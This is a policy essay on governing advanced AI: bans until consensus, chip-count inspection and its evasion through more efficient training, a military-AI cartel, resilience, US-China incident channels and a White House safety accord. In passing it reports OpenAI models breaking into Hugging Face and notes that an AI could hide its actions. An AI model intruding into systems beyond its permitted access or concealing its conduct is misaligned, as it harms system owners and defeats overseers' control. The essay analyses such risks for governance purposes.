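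Triggers have two serious weaknesses. The first visible sign of danger could come too late, particularly if an AI could hide what it was doing. And if the trigger is a new capability, such as AI that can do AI research without people, governments would have to keep their promise just when AGI looked closest. In the RAND game, a higher value for coming first increases the gain from racing, so governments might break a promise when the trigger occurs, even if it seemed easy to keep when AGI was far away.

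### A ban until there is consensus

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence that would last until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and keep it under control. People with very different politics signed it, including Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

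A ban on superintelligence would apply the strong precautionary principle to a single capability. Developers, who may now continue while experts disagree, would have to stop. This is attractive if the harm might be irreversible, because the ban does not depend on anyone noticing the danger in time. Today's AI companies would also lose little if superintelligence were clearly distinct from their current products, and a government that thinks superintelligence is impossible would not believe it was giving anything up.

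Capability may grow gradually, with no clear point at which a model becomes superintelligent. A capability limit set close to current models would be safer but would cost companies a lot, while a much higher limit would let them get close enough to cross it in secret.

It is also unclear who could declare a consensus. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Safety researchers and industry researchers gave very different answers in Field's survey, so the choice of experts could decide the result. Companies employ many of the people who know most about the newest models, and the American and Chinese governments might each trust only their own scientists. If nearly all the scientists had to agree, a few dissenters could keep the ban in place forever.

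How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. Suppose safe superintelligence has a value of 100 and a catastrophe has a value of -1,000. Waiting for a consensus would remove the risk but reduce the value of safe superintelligence to 80, because people would get the benefits later. Anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe from building now above about 1.8 percent should prefer to wait. If the consensus has only an even chance of ever coming, the value of waiting falls to 40 and the threshold rises to about 5.5 percent. The median AI researcher in 2023, who put the risk at 5 percent, would favor waiting in the first case and narrowly oppose it in the second.

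The ban also has to cover every country able to build superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that members of an agreement could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. He points out that people doubted nuclear nonproliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is a little generous, because nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and if Miotti is right about superintelligence, the ban would fail if even one country built it.

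### What inspectors could check

A government that accepts a limit will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to it. Some of what it needs to know leaves physical traces:

| What a rival wants to know | How well outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has | fairly well, if they track chips from the factory |
| Where the large data centers are | well, from satellite images and power use |
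| How large a training run is | only with access to the chips or reliable records from them |
| Whether a developer has found a more efficient method | hardly at all |
| Whether someone has copied a finished model | hardly at all |
| Whether people can control the model | unreliably, even with full access |

Miotti stresses the items at the top of this list. Nvidia designs most of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centers use as much power as a small city. He cites a project in which the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one such center in the United Arab Emirates.

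Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a country declares all its chips but secretly uses 5 percent of them for a forbidden training run. An inspector who checks the records of 60 randomly chosen chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. Sampling works only for declared chips, and China is trying to make more of its own.

Counting chips will also become less useful if developers learn to do more with fewer. Suppose a dangerous training run now needs 30,000 chips for three months, and better methods halve the number of chips needed every year. After three years, the same run would need only 3,750. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the power needed would fall from 42 megawatts to about 5, which is much easier to hide among ordinary data centers. Miotti accepts that monitoring could become impossible within a few years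 and treats this as a reason to hurry.

### The "dead zone" and a proposed cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, are much less hopeful about inspections. They think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections that could distinguish military AI from civilian AI would expose secrets. The problem is worse, they argue, because both kinds are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

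Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because it is confined to a few special buildings. An inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for a similar agency for AI models because AI is not confined in this way. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept a deal that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods.

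This argument is strong against a treaty that bans only military AI, but weaker against a limit on all training runs above a certain size, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would need chip counts and records of how the chips were used, which are sensitive but reveal far less than the model itself. But the limit would not cover a smaller model adapted for war.

Vaynman and Volpe want to make military AI easy to recognize. They propose a cartel of leading governments and companies that would require the AI in weapons to be visibly different from other AI, for example by using special chips, separate networks or a digital watermark. Members would audit one another's systems and sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology and kept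 India out of that trade until 2008.

Governments can make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart, as they did with rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Neither government had made the change to help inspectors. Military and civilian software is harder to tell apart, because a government could remove a watermark or secretly use a civilian model in a weapon.

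Companies might join for commercial reasons. Armies are rich customers and can insist on marked systems. Firms also don't want to be shut out of a market. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost $600 million a year if the United States had stayed out. Governments can also do some of the checking that firms could not afford, as customs officers do under the Kimberley Process, which keeps diamonds that finance rebel wars out of legal trade.

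The cartel would do little about loss of control. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were not weapons, so rules for marking military AI would not have covered them. Vaynman and Volpe also concede that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and brief advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore suits governments that disagree about danger much better than governments that expect AGI to give a decisive advantage, since the latter will not believe these conditions hold.

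### Resilience without anyone's consent

A government can make its own country harder to hurt without its rivals, or anyone else, agreeing that a disaster is likely. It can keep backup systems for power and payments, spread data centers out, and train people to repair networks after an attack. The American think tank CNAS accepts the Trump administration's preference for innovation, and its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the US government also track new capabilities, write contingency plans, and rehearse its response to an AI accident.

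In RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. They drew the idea from developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want to keep as many long-term options open as possible for leaders in a world with advanced AI.

Resilience can leave countries worse off in the RAND game. Suppose it cuts the shared loss in a catastrophe from 25 to 10. Two countries that were going to race anyway are better off, since each can now expect 50 instead of 35. But two countries that would have held back may now race, because the loss is less than the 16 that each gains by racing. If both do, each ends up with 50 instead of 60.

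The second half of the Rideout strategy, better defenses, could make joint restraint stable again. These defenses would make coming second less harmful, which would reduce the gain from racing. A government should therefore want protection against a rival's victory as well as against accidents.

Some of these measures could alarm a rival. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, thinks most ways of protecting an AI industry threaten nobody, and he sees no drawback in getting better at tracing attacks. Defenses against a rival's military AI are more ambiguous, because a country that could defeat the other side's forces, or keep it from retaliating, might feel safe enough to attack.

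Presenting resilience as a way to compete may help persuade officials in Washington to pay for it, but it could also alarm officials in Beijing. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents it this way and suggests that even modest advantages could build up into "decisive competitive edges". A government could reduce the alarm by sharing its methods for backing up hospitals or tracing accidents, which would protect the other country without helping it attack.

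Governments outside the two leading powers could also close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, as Aguirre (2026) urges in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. A country can do this alone, but a small one has little leverage, and Washington might treat a large market's rules as an attack on American companies.

### Tools prepared for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect little progress on global rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so they focus on what governments could prepare in advance. Diplomats could draft a treaty now, settling its scope and wording and leaving the hardest enforcement questions for later. American officials, for example, drafted a plan to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries were willing to accept it in 2016. Because the draft already existed,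 countries could then agree fairly quickly.

The paper also recommends private lines between officials, contact between technical experts, teams that can cross borders to investigate, and ways to shut a model down quickly. Predd and colleagues report that participants in RAND exercises on an imagined robot insurgency similarly wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, along with stronger infrastructure and faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks.

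Crises only sometimes lead governments to cooperate. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and tightened the rules for banks. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but countries argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and ended up with a weak pandemic agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that new rules are most likely when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers alike, when people trust the experts, and when suitable institutions already exist.

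The break-in at Hugging Face met few of these conditions. It was public and serious, but it did not hurt the major powers equally, and people could blame one American company. Prepared tools would have made a faster response possible, but President Trump would still have had to want one. Preparation also would not help after a disaster that leaves no one able to respond, so it suits the dangers LeCun expects better than those Yampolskiy expects.

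### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which both governments can want even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

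The first talks took place in September, just before Xi visited Washington. After that summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements side by side. The two are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

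Neither side promised to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China while America led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover and what each side would have to share.

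Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

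Even a modest channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI attacked a Chinese power station by accident, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered it. But Beijing would also have to believe Washington's denial, and a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The company's records would help, but sharing them again raises the problem of secrets.

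The history of military hotlines is discouraging, because governments may close them when relations are bad, which is when they are most useful. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts remained limited. Defense officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3, 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

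Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the US and China also planned to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* summarizes the speech). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, nobody can say whether a human must approve each strike or only the general plan, and neither side could easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

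Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes a limit on the speed of AI development hard to accept. The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, which they can do while they compete.

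### The White House Accord

At home, the Trump administration has chosen voluntary promises over regulation. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted these, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

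| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

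The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The quoted phrase describes what happened at Hugging Face fairly well. A president who calls the danger a hoax and chief executives who fear for humanity could both accept controls against such intrusions, because neither wants a company's AI to break into other people's computers.

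The accord requires so little agreement partly because it binds its signatories so weakly. It is not a law, and it does not limit how capable a model may become. It does not apply to Chinese developers or to American companies that have not signed. A signatory that broke its commitments would risk embarrassment and the administration's anger, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled customers or investors about its safety.

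Each company also sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, so two companies could both comply while taking very different risks. Dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has acted, which they could not do in September. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet every date in the table and still release a new model before its auditor had reported on it.
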